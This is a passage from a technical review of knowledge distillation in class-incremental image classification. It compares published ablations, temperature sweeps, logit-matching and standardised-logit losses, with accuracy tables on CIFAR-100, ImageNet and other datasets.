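Deng and colleagues also tested whether long weight vectors explain the bias. They rescaled the vectors so that every step's had the same average length, an operation similar to Weight Aligning but applied only once, after training. With this change, the drop from removing the match went from 15.2 to 15.7 points for DER++, and from 23.7 to 15.1 points for DER, which doesn't use the exemplars' labels. Unequal lengths therefore accounted for little of the bias in DER++ and about a third in DER. Long vectors are linked to recency bias in Zhao and colleagues' setting, but a network can be biased without them.

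The same offset changes how replay methods compare. Final accuracies, averaged over 32 runs, were:

| Method | As trained | After the offset |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replay with labels | 21.8% | 36.0% |
| ER-ACE, which changes how new and replayed images enter the loss | 34.6% | 36.3% |
| DER | 35.2% | 40.9% |
| DER++ | 37.0% | 41.7% |

ER-ACE's 12.8-point advantage over plain replay almost disappeared, so nearly all of it came from reducing bias. The two methods that match logits kept an advantage of about five points, which a single offset can't produce. ER-ACE and DER have similar final accuracies, so comparing those alone would not have shown this difference.

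The right offset depends on how common the newest classes are. When Deng and colleagues kept the old offset but changed the test set so that the last step's classes made up half of it, every model lost 6 to 8 points. Bias Correction has the same weakness in principle, since Wu and colleagues fit it on equal numbers of images per class.

Ordinary distillation splits exactly into two parts. One matches how much probability the old model gives to each group of classes, and the other matches how it divides the probability within a group. Deng and colleagues also tested these parts by training new networks on 50 labelled images per CIFAR-100 class, plus the outputs of an old model that had learned only half the classes. Matching the split between groups lowered accuracy by 9.7 points compared with training on the labels alone, and the offset removed nearly all of that drop. Matching within groups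 raised accuracy with or without the offset. When the old model had also trained for one pass on all the classes, swapping the probabilities it gave to the wrong classes within each group lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, even after the offset.

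## Ablations: removing the distillation term, with and without exemplars

The most direct test of the distillation term is to remove it and measure the change in accuracy. Without exemplars, accuracy falls sharply. With exemplars, the cross-entropy term also trains on old classes, and the published results conflict. Some researchers found that distillation raises accuracy by several points, and others found that it lowers accuracy by as much or more.

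### The same benchmark with and without exemplars

Masana and colleagues ran experiments with and without exemplars on CIFAR-100, in ten steps of 10 classes, and averaged ten runs. They added Li and Hoiem's distillation term to fine-tuning, with no bias correction. The figures are percentage accuracies over all classes seen so far.

| Exemplars | Method | After 2 steps | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
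| None | Fine-tuning | 38.2 | 18.6 | 10.1 |
| None | With distillation | 55.4 | 41.6 | 30.2 |
| 2,000 in total | Fine-tuning | 65.7 | 51.7 | 37.9 |
| 2,000 in total | With distillation | 63.4 | 46.2 | 30.8 |
| 20 per class | Fine-tuning | 49.9 | 38.9 | 34.6 |
| 20 per class | With distillation | 51.0 | 32.6 | 27.2 |

Without exemplars, the term tripled final accuracy. With 2,000 exemplars it cost 7.1 points, and with 20 per class it cost 7.4.

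The network with distillation ended at about 30% with or without 2,000 exemplars. This is odd because exemplars are real, correctly labelled images of old classes. The cross-entropy term may explain it. In exemplar-free fine-tuning, this term covers only the current step's classes, so it doesn't push the old logits down. With exemplars, it covers all classes, so each step's 5,000 new images outweigh the 2,000 exemplars and lower the old logits together. Normalising over the old classes doesn't prevent this.

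Masana and colleagues also tested Learning without Memorizing, a method that keeps both the network's outputs and its attention maps (the image regions that drive a prediction) close to the old model's. They conclude that it beats fine-tuning with exemplars. With 2,000 exemplars, it did after five steps (52.7% against 51.7%) but not after ten (37.4% against 37.9%).

*A Comprehensive Study of Class Incremental Learning Algorithms for Visual Tasks* (Belouadah, Popescu and Kanellos, 2020) reports the exemplar-free comparison on CIFAR-100 and on three larger datasets, which cover ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 1,000 people's faces and 1,000 landmarks. The figures are top-five accuracies averaged over every step after the first, and the table covers ten equal steps.

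| Dataset | Fine-tuning | Distillation | Fine-tuning, original class weights restored | Frozen features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 20.6% | 45.3% | 61.0% | 73.9% |
| Faces | 21.3% | 53.3% | 90.9% | 92.3% |
| Landmarks | 21.3% | 58.8% | 68.8% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.3% | 79.5% | 55.1% | 65.2% |

Distillation beat plain fine-tuning on every dataset, by 25 to 58 points, but it was the best method only on CIFAR-100. On the three large datasets, it did worse than a method that takes less computation, which fine-tunes without distillation and then restores each old class's final-layer weights from when the network first learned that class. Freezing the features and training a separate linear classifier for each class did better still. Belouadah and colleagues suggest that distillation scales badly because confusion among the old classes grows with their number.

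### iCaRL's own ablation

Rebuffi and colleagues' best-known result is that iCaRL beats fine-tuning by a wide margin. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of distillation because, as Belouadah and Popescu (2020) pointed out in *ScaIL*, iCaRL had 2,000 exemplars and fine-tuning had none. The iCaRL paper also contains a fairer test that removes one component at a time.

The loss in that test uses a sigmoid output for each class, as LwF.MC does. With $g_y = 1/(1+e^{-o_y})$ for the new model's output and $q_y$ for the old model's, the distillation term is

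$$-\sum_{y=1}^{n}\left[q_y \log g_y + (1-q_y)\log(1-g_y)\right]$$

The gradient on each old logit is $g_y - q_y$. These gradients don't have to sum to zero, so the term can move all the old logits up or down together. In the earlier leopard example, lowering the old logits from 4, 1 and 0 to 1, −2 and −3 leaves the softmax form unchanged but raises the sigmoid form by 2.10. The sigmoid form therefore constrains the overall level of the old logits, as logit matching does. It doesn't constrain the wolf logit, although the label term trains the wolf output towards zero on exemplars.

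This loss makes little use of exemplar labels. Its label term covers only the new classes, so for a stored leopard photograph, the target for the leopard output is whatever the old model gave it. If the old model gave 0.4 for leopard and 0.5 for tiger, training reproduces the mistake. An ordinary label loss would set the targets to 1 for leopard and 0 for tiger.

Rebuffi and colleagues ran the ablation on CIFAR-100 with 2,000 exemplars. They classified test images both by the nearest exemplar mean and by the trained final layer. The figures are average incremental accuracies in per cent, and the last column shows distillation without exemplars.

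| Classes per step | Exemplar means, no distillation | Exemplar means, distillation | Trained layer, no distillation | Trained layer, distillation | Distillation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6 | 57.0 | 57.0 | 36.6 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 57.9 | 61.2 | 56.7 | 50.9 | 32.6 |
| 10 | 59.9 | 64.1 | 58.1 | 59.3 | 44.4 |
| 20 | 63.2 | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.6 | 54.4 |
| 50 | 65.3 | 68.6 | 61.5 | 68.2 | 64.5 |

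With exemplar means, distillation added three to four points at five or more classes per step and lowered the score by 0.6 at two. With the trained layer, its effect ranged from adding 6.7 points at 50 classes per step to subtracting 20.4 at two. Two classes per step means 49 successive rounds of distillation. The old model's mistakes can build up over these rounds, and the exemplars' labels don't correct them.

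Whether exemplars or distillation helps more also depends on the number of steps. With ten classes per step and the trained layer, distillation alone scored 44.4%, exemplars alone 58.1% and both together 59.3%. With two steps of 50 classes, distillation alone scored 64.5% and exemplars alone 61.5%.

Javed and Shafait nevertheless concluded that iCaRL works mainly because it applies distillation to the exemplars. They reached this by elimination, after finding that random exemplars did as well as herded ones and that the trained layer did as well as exemplar means once they removed its bias. They did not test a version without the distillation term. Rebuffi and colleagues' results support Javed and Shafait's conclusion when there are few steps, but at ten classes per step the exemplars matter more than the distillation term.

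Javed and Shafait's experiments help to explain the 20.4-point drop in accuracy. For two classes per step, they replaced the sigmoids with a softmax at $T = 3$, and the trained layer reached 58.2%, against 57.8% for exemplar means. Rebuffi and colleagues, using separate code, got 57.0% from the trained layer without distillation. The drop therefore came from the bias that the sigmoid form of the distillation loss left in the final layer. Without that bias, distillation made little difference at this step size.

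### Large datasets

Belouadah and Popescu gave fine-tuning and iCaRL the same number of exemplars and compared their top-five accuracy on four datasets. In ten steps on ImageNet with 20,000 exemplars, fine-tuning scored 77.0% and iCaRL 62.5%. The gap was similar on faces (96.0% against 83.9%, with 10,000 exemplars) and on landmarks (95.8% against 82.5%, with 8,000). On CIFAR-100, iCaRL scored higher than fine-tuning, with 85.1% against 80.0% for 1,000 exemplars and 83.2% against 63.3% for 250. They conclude that distillation is useful only for small datasets.

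They also state that distillation lowered accuracy in every configuration on the three large datasets. One of their own results contradicts this, since with 5,000 ImageNet exemplars iCaRL scored 60.9% and fine-tuning 60.0%. But iCaRL classifies by exemplar means, and fine-tuning reached 69.6% when Belouadah and Popescu gave it the same classifier.

To see where accuracy was lost, they counted top-one errors for plain fine-tuning and for iCaRL's distillation network. Both used the smallest memory, 5,000 exemplars for ImageNet and 250 for CIFAR-100. The table shows the counts after the last of ten steps.

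| Test images | ImageNet, fine-tuning | ImageNet, distillation | CIFAR-100, fine-tuning | CIFAR-100, distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old class, correct | 3,119 | 1,562 | 467 | 2,251 |
| Old class, mistaken for another old class | 2,388 | 14,556 | 601 | 3,743 |
| Old class, mistaken for a new class | 39,493 | 28,882 | 7,932 | 3,006 |
| New class, correct | 4,248 | 3,662 | 915 | 814 |
| New class, wrong | 752 | 1,338 | 85 | 186 |

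On both datasets, sigmoid distillation reduced old-new errors but increased old-old errors about sixfold. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite with the softmax form, which removed a quarter of the old-old errors and added some old-new ones. The sigmoid form keeps the old logits from falling, which is consistent with the drop in old-new errors.

On CIFAR-100, many of the old images that distillation kept the network from assigning to new classes were assigned to the correct old class, and overall accuracy rose from 13.8% to 30.7%. On ImageNet, almost none were. The network trained with distillation assigned 16,118 old images to old classes, but only 10% of those assignments were correct, and overall accuracy fell from 14.7% to 10.4%.

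Belouadah and Popescu attribute this to distillation passing on the errors that imbalanced training causes. On ImageNet, when the model mistook one old class for another, it mostly predicted a class from the most recent old step. Those classes were new and over-represented when the old model was trained. Ahn and colleagues found the same skew in the old model's predictions.

The results on the face dataset give reason to doubt that distillation itself is to blame. After the last step, plain fine-tuning recognised 24,196 of 45,000 old faces and the distillation network recognised 1,131. A loss meant to preserve old classes should not do twenty times worse than no protection, so something else in the training may have gone wrong. The two methods were trained differently. iCaRL ran on its authors' public code, with sigmoid outputs, a learning rate of 2.0 and 60 passes over the data in each step.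 Fine-tuning ran on Belouadah and Popescu's own code, with a softmax, a learning rate of at most 0.05 in the later steps, and 35 passes. They checked one difference by training fine-tuning once in the software library that iCaRL uses, and got a similar accuracy. That leaves the loss and the training schedule as possible causes.

### The same method in different code

In the larger study, Belouadah and colleagues replaced the original iCaRL code with another group's version because, they say, it performs better. The table compares both versions with fine-tuning that uses the same exemplar-mean classifier but no distillation. All three methods select exemplars by herding and learn in ten steps.

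| Dataset | Exemplars | iCaRL, original code | iCaRL, second code | No distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 20,000 | 62.5% | 79.3% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet | 5,000 | 60.9% | 71.0% | 75.0% |
| Faces | 10,000 | 83.9% | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| Faces | 2,500 | 78.2% | 93.9% | 94.0% |
| Landmarks | 8,000 | 82.5% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Landmarks | 2,000 | 76.2% | 91.8% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 85.1% | 66.5% | 85.1% |
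| CIFAR-100 | 250 | 83.2% | 47.9% | 76.0% |

The second version of iCaRL scored 10 to 17 points higher than the first on the three large datasets and 19 to 35 points lower on CIFAR-100. These changes are larger than most of the differences that the studies attribute to distillation. Removing distillation from the second version raised scores by only 0.1 to 4.0 points on the large datasets, so most of the harm in the earlier paper came from the training recipe. The earlier paper's finding that distillation helps on CIFAR-100 also depends on the code, because removing the term from the second version raised scores there by 19 to 28 points.

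The number of steps has a more consistent effect. With the smallest memory and the second version, removing distillation gained 4.0 points on ImageNet with 10 steps, 20.6 with 20 and 24.0 with 50. On faces the gains were 0.1, 5.5 and 12.9 points, and on landmarks 0.8, 5.1 and 7.5. Rebuffi and colleagues found the same trend on CIFAR-100, where distillation's benefit disappeared as the steps became smaller and more numerous.

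Belouadah and colleagues rank plain fine-tuning above iCaRL overall when both have exemplars. Their summary score divides a method's shortfall from joint training by joint training's error rate and averages the result over 20 configurations, so values closer to zero are better. Fine-tuning scores −5.19 and iCaRL −7.36. The ranking mostly reflects results on faces and landmarks, because the division gives easy datasets a lot of weight. Joint training has an error rate of 0.8% on faces and 7.7% on ImageNet, so a point lost on faces counts almost ten times as much as a point lost on ImageNet.

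### Distillation with a bias correction

The comparisons so far mostly test distillation without correcting for recency bias, or with exemplar means as the only correction. This matters because distillation added nothing to final accuracy in Zhao and colleagues' experiments until they corrected the bias by rescaling the final layer, after which it added 8.4 points.

Belouadah and colleagues' best method overall, with a score of −3.62, uses no distillation. It fine-tunes with exemplars and then divides each class's probability by that class's share of the training images. In step five of the running example, a new class has 500 images and an old class has 25, so this raises the old classes' probabilities by a factor of 20 relative to the new ones, which is the same as adding 3.0 to every old logit.

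Bias Correction, which uses distillation, has a slightly worse overall score (−4.03) than the method without distillation. But with ten steps, it beat that method in all 12 combinations of dataset and memory size, by 0.1 to 4.4 points. It scored 85.5% against 84.3% on ImageNet with 20,000 exemplars, and 83.5% against 79.1% on CIFAR-100 with 250 exemplars.

It lost in seven of the eight configurations with 20 or 50 steps, where memory was smallest, and its worst result was 19.6% on CIFAR-100 with 50 steps. Belouadah and colleagues say this happens because its validation set becomes too small to fit the correction. These results are therefore not good evidence against distillation.

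These results also weaken the idea that distillation fails on large datasets. Masana and colleagues tested methods on ImageNet, split into 25 steps of 40 classes, with 20 exemplars per class. The two best, Bias Correction at 32.4% and iCaRL at 30.2%, both use distillation and address recency bias. Distillation without a correction for that bias was among the worst.

Their results on the running example, with CIFAR-100 in five steps and 2,000 exemplars, separate the two components to some extent:

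| Method | Distillation | Bias correction | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | No | No | 40.9% |
| IL2M, which rescales old-class scores using stored statistics | No | Yes | 45.6% |
| iCaRL | Yes | Exemplar means | 43.5% |
| Bias Correction | Yes | Yes | 45.7% |
| Balanced fine-tuning (EEIL) | Yes | Yes | 47.6% |

The method with only a correction trailed the best method with both components by 2.0 points and Bias Correction by 0.1. These gaps are much smaller than Zhao and colleagues measured, but the methods here also use different corrections, so the table can't show exactly how much distillation contributes. Deng and colleagues' replay experiments, where logit matching kept its five-point lead after the offset, offer a cleaner comparison.

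Masana and colleagues also found settings where neither distillation nor bias correction helped much. When they trained one network to recognize flowers, indoor scenes, birds, cars, aircraft and human actions in turn, with five exemplars per class, no method clearly beat fine-tuning with exemplars. They suggest that when the tasks differ this much, the main difficulty is telling apart classes that the network never saw together. Neither component directly trains the network to do that.

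### The quality of the teacher

Belouadah and colleagues note that distillation was designed for a strong teacher trained on a large, balanced dataset. Class-incremental learning comes closest to this when the first step is large and later steps add few classes. They tested such a case on 100 ImageNet classes, with 60 in the first step and five in each of eight later steps. The memory held six or seven exemplars for each of the first 60 classes and four for each later one. Average top-one accuracy was 27.7% for fine-tuning, 38.5% for fine-tuning with the frequency correction, 51.6% for iCaRL and 52.5% for Bias Correction. The two methods with distillation, iCaRL and Bias Correction, led by at least 13 points, but they differ from fine-tuning in more than the distillation term.

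Few-shot class-incremental learning has a similar first step, but each later class has only a handful of images. Tao, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning*, dropped the distillation term. They argue that learning a class from five images takes a large learning rate and strong gradients, which make the old outputs unstable and the distillation term hard to minimise. Their method spreads a few hundred reference points over the feature space after the first step and penalises their movement. A second term moves the features of new images towards the right reference points and keeps neighbouring points of different classes apart.

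They tested combinations of these terms on miniImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with small images. The network learned 60 classes with full data, then eight groups of five classes with five images per class. Final accuracy was 18.7% with distillation alone, 21.8% with the reference-point penalty alone, and 24.4% with the full method. Adding distillation to the full method lowered final accuracy to 23.5%, and the drop reached 2.6 points partway through the sequence.

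The comparison shows that distillation adds nothing once another term protects the features. It doesn't show that distillation is worse than no protection, because every run used distillation or the other term. In Tao and colleagues' experiment with 200 bird species, two methods that use distillation, iCaRL and balanced fine-tuning, ended at 21.2% and 22.1% accuracy. Plain fine-tuning ended at 17.2% and their own method at 26.3%. They fixed the weight of the distillation term at 1 in all these runs, so a better-tuned weight might have changed the result.

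*FSC-Net* tests the effect of removing distillation when the teacher is biased towards the newest classes. After its fast network learns each group of classes, its slow network consolidates on 200 stored images per group. Consolidating without distillation from the fast network raised the slow network's final accuracy from 90.2% to 91.7% on the digits, learned in five steps, and from 31.6% to 33.3% on CIFAR-10. The gain was statistically significant on the digits ($p = 0.021$) but not on CIFAR-10 ($p = 0.065$).

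The slow network kept a distillation term with a weight of 0.3 while the fast network learned each group. The result is evidence against copying a teacher that has just learned new classes, but the experiment didn't test copying a model frozen before the step.

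## Experiments on the form of the loss: temperature, logit matching and normalisation

Many experiments change the form of the distillation term, for example its temperature or the classes in its softmax. Their results are hard to interpret because the experiments often also change the term's weight or use a larger network.

### Other ways to compare outputs

Li and Hoiem tested three alternatives to their distillation loss at $T = 2$: the sum of absolute differences between the old and new models' probabilities, the sum of squared differences, and ordinary cross-entropy. Distillation did slightly better than all three. They concluded that the network has to keep its old outputs, but that the measure of similarity isn't crucial.

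All four losses compare probabilities within the old task, so none of them changes when every old logit falls by the same amount. Task-incremental tests can't detect such a fall either.

Constraining something other than the outputs made more difference. Penalising the squared change in the shared weights did worse than distillation. Li and Hoiem attribute this to the way many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the outputs. They also tried fine-tuning the shared layers at a tenth of the usual learning rate. After learning the bird species, that network scored 52.2% on ImageNet and 54.9% on the birds, against 54.7% and 57.7% with distillation.

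### Temperature sweeps

Li and Hoiem's $T = 2$ has become the convention, although their grid search changed the weight of the term along with the temperature.

Javed and Shafait argue that a higher temperature reduces bias, because softer targets give some probability to every old class, even a class such as whale, which resembles none of the new images. With two CIFAR-100 classes per step, their results were stable from $T = 3$ to $T = 10$. In their MNIST test with missing digits, the bias against those digits was larger at $T = 2$ than at $T = 5$. They included the $T^2$ factor, so the weight of the distillation term stayed roughly constant across temperatures. Temperature may not explain all of their gain over iCaRL's original trained layer, since they also replaced the sigmoids with a softmax.

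Other sweeps found different optima:

- In *ICARE* (2026), a method for incremental text classification, average accuracy peaked at $T = 5$ among six values from 1 to 10. It reached 87.77%, and forgetting was lowest there, at 8.75%. The highest accuracy in the sequence stayed around 96% at every temperature.
- In *An Incremental Learning Approach to Automatically Recognize Pulmonary Diseases* (2022), which classifies chest X-rays, the best value varied by dataset but usually lay between 2 and 2.5.
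- In *DFIL* (2023), a deepfake detector, forgetting after the last reported dataset was 7.01 at $T = 20$ and 8.16 at $T = 30$. Earlier in the sequence, $T = 30$ had the lower forgetting. This is domain-incremental learning, where the classes stay the same.

*Continual-learning-based framework for structural damage recognition* (2024) found that temperature significantly affected how well the network retained the first task but had a negligible effect on how well it learned the second.

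The best temperature probably depends on how many classes resemble each other. *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reports that, in ordinary distillation, datasets of similar classes, such as pet breeds, need higher temperatures than CIFAR-100. A breed may be related to ten or more others, while a CIFAR-100 class may be related to only two or three. But a high temperature can only expose what the old model has learned. The paper suggests that a teacher pretrained on ImageNet has learned little about the differences between car models, because ImageNet has only generic classes such as "passenger car".

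The number of classes per step may matter too. In *Knowledge Distillation for Incremental Learning in Semantic Segmentation* (2019), where the network labels every pixel of an image, temperature scaling helped most when the network learned one class at a time.

These sweeps support a temperature above 1, but no single value. None of them could fix the free offset between old and new classes.

### Matching logits stored during training

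Dark Experience Replay, which Buzzega and colleagues introduced in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020), is the logit replay that Deng and colleagues tested. It needs no copy of the old model. For a stored image $x'$ with logits $z'$ recorded during training, it adds

$$\alpha\,\lVert z' - o(x')\rVert^2$$

to the loss, where $o(x')$ is the network's current output and $\alpha$ is a weight. Buzzega and colleagues match logits instead of probabilities because the softmax discards information, including the overall level of the logits. The method also works when nobody marks where one step ends and the next begins, since it never has to save a model at a boundary.

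The stored logits come from a network that is still learning. Suppose the method stores the logits 2.5, 1 and 0.5 for leopard, tiger and bus when it sees a leopard photograph during step one. These remain the target even if the finished step-one network would give the photograph 4, 1 and 0. Buzzega and colleagues found that such unfinished targets help. The network ends in a flatter minimum, where small weight changes raise the loss less, and its confidence matches its accuracy better.

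However, matching stored logits also trains the network to reproduce any mistakes in them. A wolf photograph stored just after a step begins may still have leopard as its highest logit, because the network has barely trained on wolves. The variant DER++ therefore also trains on the stored images' labels, which added less than two points in Deng and colleagues' experiments.

The abbreviation DER also stands for Dynamically Expandable Representation, an unrelated method that adds a new feature extractor at each step.

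### Matching the direction of the features

Hou and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Unified Classifier Incrementally via Rebalancing*, apply their main distillation constraint to the features and not to the logits. As Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Densely Distilling Cumulative Knowledge for Continual Learning*, describe it, the loss keeps the new model's feature vector pointing in a similar direction to the old model's. With $\hat{\phi}$ for the old features and $\phi$ for the new ones, this is a cosine penalty:

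$$1 - \frac{\hat{\phi}^{\top}\phi}{\lVert\hat{\phi}\rVert\,\lVert\phi\rVert}$$

A feature vector that changes from (3, 4) to (6, 8) keeps its direction, so the penalty is zero. In an ordinary final layer without bias terms, this change would double every logit. Hou and colleagues also recommend a cosine final layer, which divides the features and the class weights by their lengths, so doubling the features does not change its scores.

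If the feature directions and the old class weights both stay fixed, every old-class score stays fixed, including its level, so the constraint is stronger than old-class normalisation on the images it covers. Like logit matching on old classes, it doesn't limit how high the wolf score can rise on a leopard photograph.

Shi and colleagues compared this method with several others on CIFAR-100, with 50 classes in the first step, ten in each of the next five, and 20 exemplars per class. Its average incremental accuracy was 63.2%, compared with 58.2% for iCaRL and 56.8% for Bias Correction. The comparison is between complete methods, so the five-point lead over iCaRL doesn't isolate the effect of the cosine penalty.

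### The stability gap

The scores so far were measured at the end of a step, but Gao, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining Fairness in Logit-based Knowledge Distillation for Class-Incremental Learning*, tracked accuracy at every training iteration. They trained with Li and Hoiem's method on the running example, without exemplars. When step two began, accuracy on the first 20 classes dropped from about 80% to about 40%, and it only partly recovered during the step. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars named this pattern the stability gap in 2023.

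Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to the distillation term's near-zero gradient at the start of a step.

Gao and colleagues tracked two versions of the distillation term, one using cross-entropy between the old and new probabilities and the other using Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The KL version forgot less and recovered more, which they explain by its ability to transfer finer information about the relative probabilities. Their formulas suggest a simpler reason, which is that the KL version is weighted more heavily. The two measures differ by a quantity that depends only on the old model, so they have the same gradient. But they multiply the KL version by $T^2$ and not the cross-entropy version, which gives the KL version four times the weight at $T = 2$. A heavier distillation term would be expected to forget less.

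### Normalising over all classes

Gao and colleagues then computed the new model's softmax over old and new classes together and left the old model's targets unchanged, which amounts to a zero target for every new class. The drop became much smaller, and the network recovered almost all of its accuracy on the first 20 classes, but its accuracy on the 20 new classes stayed at 0%. Its confusion matrix was almost the same as the old model's, so it was still assigning photographs of new classes to old ones.

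This is the conflict between a zero target and the labels, and the old model's confidence makes it worse. The old model gave more than 90% probability to a single old class on 35.6% of the new images, and more than 50% to one on 78.4%.

Confident targets alone don't explain an accuracy of exactly zero. With equal weights on the two terms, $T = 2$ with the $T^2$ factor, and a cross-entropy softmax over all classes, the best fit gives the correct new class a probability of about 26% when the old model is certain of one old class, so the image is misclassified. That probability rises to about 58%, enough to classify the image correctly, when the old model spreads its probability evenly over 20 old classes. Some new images should therefore be classified correctly.

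The cross-entropy term may explain the rest. Gao and colleagues' formula for it sums over new classes only and doesn't specify which classes the softmax covers. If the softmax also covers only new classes, the term compares wolf with fox but never with leopard. Then no part of the loss pushes the wolf logit above the old-class logits, and the zero target pushes it down.

### Standardised logits

Gao and colleagues conclude that the distillation term should take account of the new classes without forcing the new model to copy the old logits exactly. Before the softmax, their method standardises each image's logits by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This preserves the order of the classes but lets the new model's logits have a different mean and spread from the old model's.

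The leopard photograph's old logits of 4, 1 and 0 have a mean of 1.67 and a standard deviation of 2.08, so they standardise to 1.12, −0.32 and −0.80. In a softmax, subtracting the mean has no effect, and dividing by 2.08 is the same as using a temperature of 2.08. Standardisation therefore gives each image its own temperature, which is higher when the logits are more spread out. In Gao and colleagues' example, standardisation changes the old model's probabilities from 0.149, 0.740 and 0.111 to 0.225, 0.587 and 0.188.

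The paper's equation and pseudo-code give different versions of the loss. Both compute the mean and standard deviation of the new model's logits over all classes. The equation then applies the softmax to all classes, while the pseudo-code applies it only to the old classes. The next table shows the loss on the leopard photograph at $T = 1$ when the wolf logit is 2.

| Version | Old logits unchanged | All old logits fall by 3 |
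|---|---|---|
| Equation (softmax over all classes) | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Pseudo-code (softmax over old classes) | 0.012 | 0.004 |

The fall in the old logits changes the prediction from leopard to wolf. The equation's loss triples, but the pseudo-code's loss decreases slightly. In the pseudo-code, the new classes affect the loss only through the standard deviation, which changes the spread of the old logits but doesn't stop them from falling together.

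Gao and colleagues report one set of results and don't specify whether it came from the equation or the pseudo-code. One of their illustrations fits the pseudo-code better. It shows a new model that classifies a new image correctly while its distillation loss is close to zero. Under the equation, with three old classes and one new one, the correct class would have at least a quarter of the probability, so the loss would be at least 0.29.

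A second loss compares images instead of classes. For a given old class, such as leopard, it takes the logits of all the images in a training batch, standardises them, and applies a softmax across the images. Matching the result to the old model's preserves which images look more like leopards. Gao and colleagues call the two parts the inter-class and intra-class losses.

If we ignore the rescaling, the pseudo-code's inter-class loss allows all old logits on an image to shift by the same amount, which can vary between images. The intra-class loss allows one class's logits to shift by the same amount on all images, and that amount can vary between classes. Together, the losses allow only a shift that is the same for every old class and every image in the batch, which an offset fitted after training can correct.

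### What standardisation gained

The table shows final accuracy after Gao and colleagues replaced the distillation term in Learning without Forgetting, using no exemplars. ImageNet-Subset has 100 classes. In the "half first" rows, the first step has 50 classes and the rest are split equally among the later steps.

| Benchmark | Standard term | Inter-class loss | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 5 steps | 37.55% | 38.70% | 46.09% |
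| CIFAR-100, 10 steps | 21.70% | 19.64% | 22.81% |
| CIFAR-100, half first, then 5 steps | 21.60% | 21.77% | 26.36% |
| CIFAR-100, half first, then 10 steps | 15.62% | 20.10% | 22.80% |
| ImageNet-Subset, 5 steps | 34.63% | 28.47% | 34.96% |
| ImageNet-Subset, 10 steps | 20.08% | 17.15% | 19.17% |
| ImageNet-Subset, half first, then 5 steps | 21.06% | 18.81% | 21.46% |
| ImageNet-Subset, half first, then 10 steps | 11.27% | 11.87% | 14.58% |

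Using the two losses together raised accuracy by 8.5 points on five-step CIFAR-100 but lowered it by 0.9 points on ten-step ImageNet-Subset. The inter-class loss alone lowered accuracy in four of the eight settings.

Much of the five-step gain may come from the weight on the loss. Gao and colleagues also varied the weights of the two parts on that benchmark:

| Inter-class weight | Intra-class weight | Final accuracy |
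|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 38.70% |
| 2 | 0 | 47.51% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 47.02% |
| 1 | 1 | 46.09% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 38.70% |
| 0 | 2 | 17.03% |

Doubling the weight of the inter-class loss raised accuracy by almost nine points, to above the result with both losses at equal weight. Standardised logits plausibly need more weight, because dividing by the standard deviation also divides the gradient on the original logits. Gao and colleagues gave the standard term a weight of 1 and don't report it at 2, so the gain from standardisation can't be separated from the gain from a heavier loss. Their text gives the weights behind the 46.09% as one half each, but their table lists the same figure under weights of 1 and 1.

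The batch size had an even larger effect. When training started with 50 CIFAR-100 classes and continued for five more steps, increasing the batch size from 128 to 256 raised final accuracy from 26.36% to 51.71%. Gao and colleagues attribute the gain to the intra-class loss, which compares more images in a larger batch, but they do not report a run of the standard term with a batch size of 256.

The losses also helped methods that store exemplars. On five-step CIFAR-100, Bias Correction rose from 48.2% to 58.3% and Weight Aligning from 53.9% to 56.8%. Both starting points were below published results, though. Wu and colleagues reported 56.7% for Bias Correction on the same benchmark, and Zhao and colleagues 59.2% for Weight Aligning, with a different network. The average five-step gain over six methods was 5.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.1 on ImageNet-Subset.

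In *Topology-aware Knowledge Preservation for Class-Incremental Learning*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026) later listed Gao and colleagues' method at 45.4% on ten-step CIFAR-100, below plain iCaRL at 48.9%. They don't specify which base method they added the losses to. Gao and colleagues had measured an improvement, from 42.0% for iCaRL alone to 48.1% with their losses.

### Gains from the loss with the same network

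Shi and colleagues' Dense Knowledge Distillation sets the weight on the distillation term from the number of old and new classes and how similar they are. It also uses a separate softmax for every possible combination of old steps. With two old steps, the groups are the classes of step one, the classes of step two, and both together. With four old steps, there are 15 groups. Since using every group takes a lot of computation, a lighter version picks one at random for each training update.

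The next table gives average incremental accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 50 classes in the first step and 20 exemplars per class.

| Groups in the softmax | 5 further steps | 10 further steps | Training time, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All old classes together | 65.73% | 64.41% | 1.9 hours |
| Each old step separately | 66.65% | 64.70% | 2.1 hours |
| Every combination | 67.53% | 65.13% | 2.8 hours |
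| One random combination per update | 67.51% | 65.06% | 2.0 hours |

Every row uses the same network, so the gain of 1.8 points over five steps comes from the loss, though the adaptive weight may account for part of it. Separate softmaxes beat a joint one here, as they did for SS-IL. Shi and colleagues also added the random version to an existing method and tested it with five different class orders. Accuracy rose in all five, by 0.5 to 1.2 points.

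The extra groups don't add a new constraint in principle, because a new model that matches every difference between old logits minimises both the joint softmax loss and the loss for every smaller group. They do change how much each error counts. When the old model gives the classes of step one only 1% of its probability, errors among them barely affect the joint softmax loss, but they count fully in a softmax over those classes alone. No group includes a new class, so these losses don't constrain the level of the old logits relative to the new ones.

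The random version works less well in long sequences. With 50 further steps that each add one class, the last step has more than $10^{15}$ possible groups, and training can sample only a tiny fraction of them. Accuracy in this setting was 57.3%, compared with 61.5% for a method that preserves features.

Zang and colleagues report a much larger gain from a loss on features. They treat the features of a batch of stored images as a cloud of points and describe its shape with persistent homology. This technique connects points within a growing distance of each other and records when clusters merge and when loops appear and fill in. Their loss penalises differences between the old and new models' shapes for the same images. Adding it to iCaRL raised final accuracy on ten-step CIFAR-100 from 48.9% to 61.5%, and also adding a second branch that samples old classes more often raised it to 62.9%.

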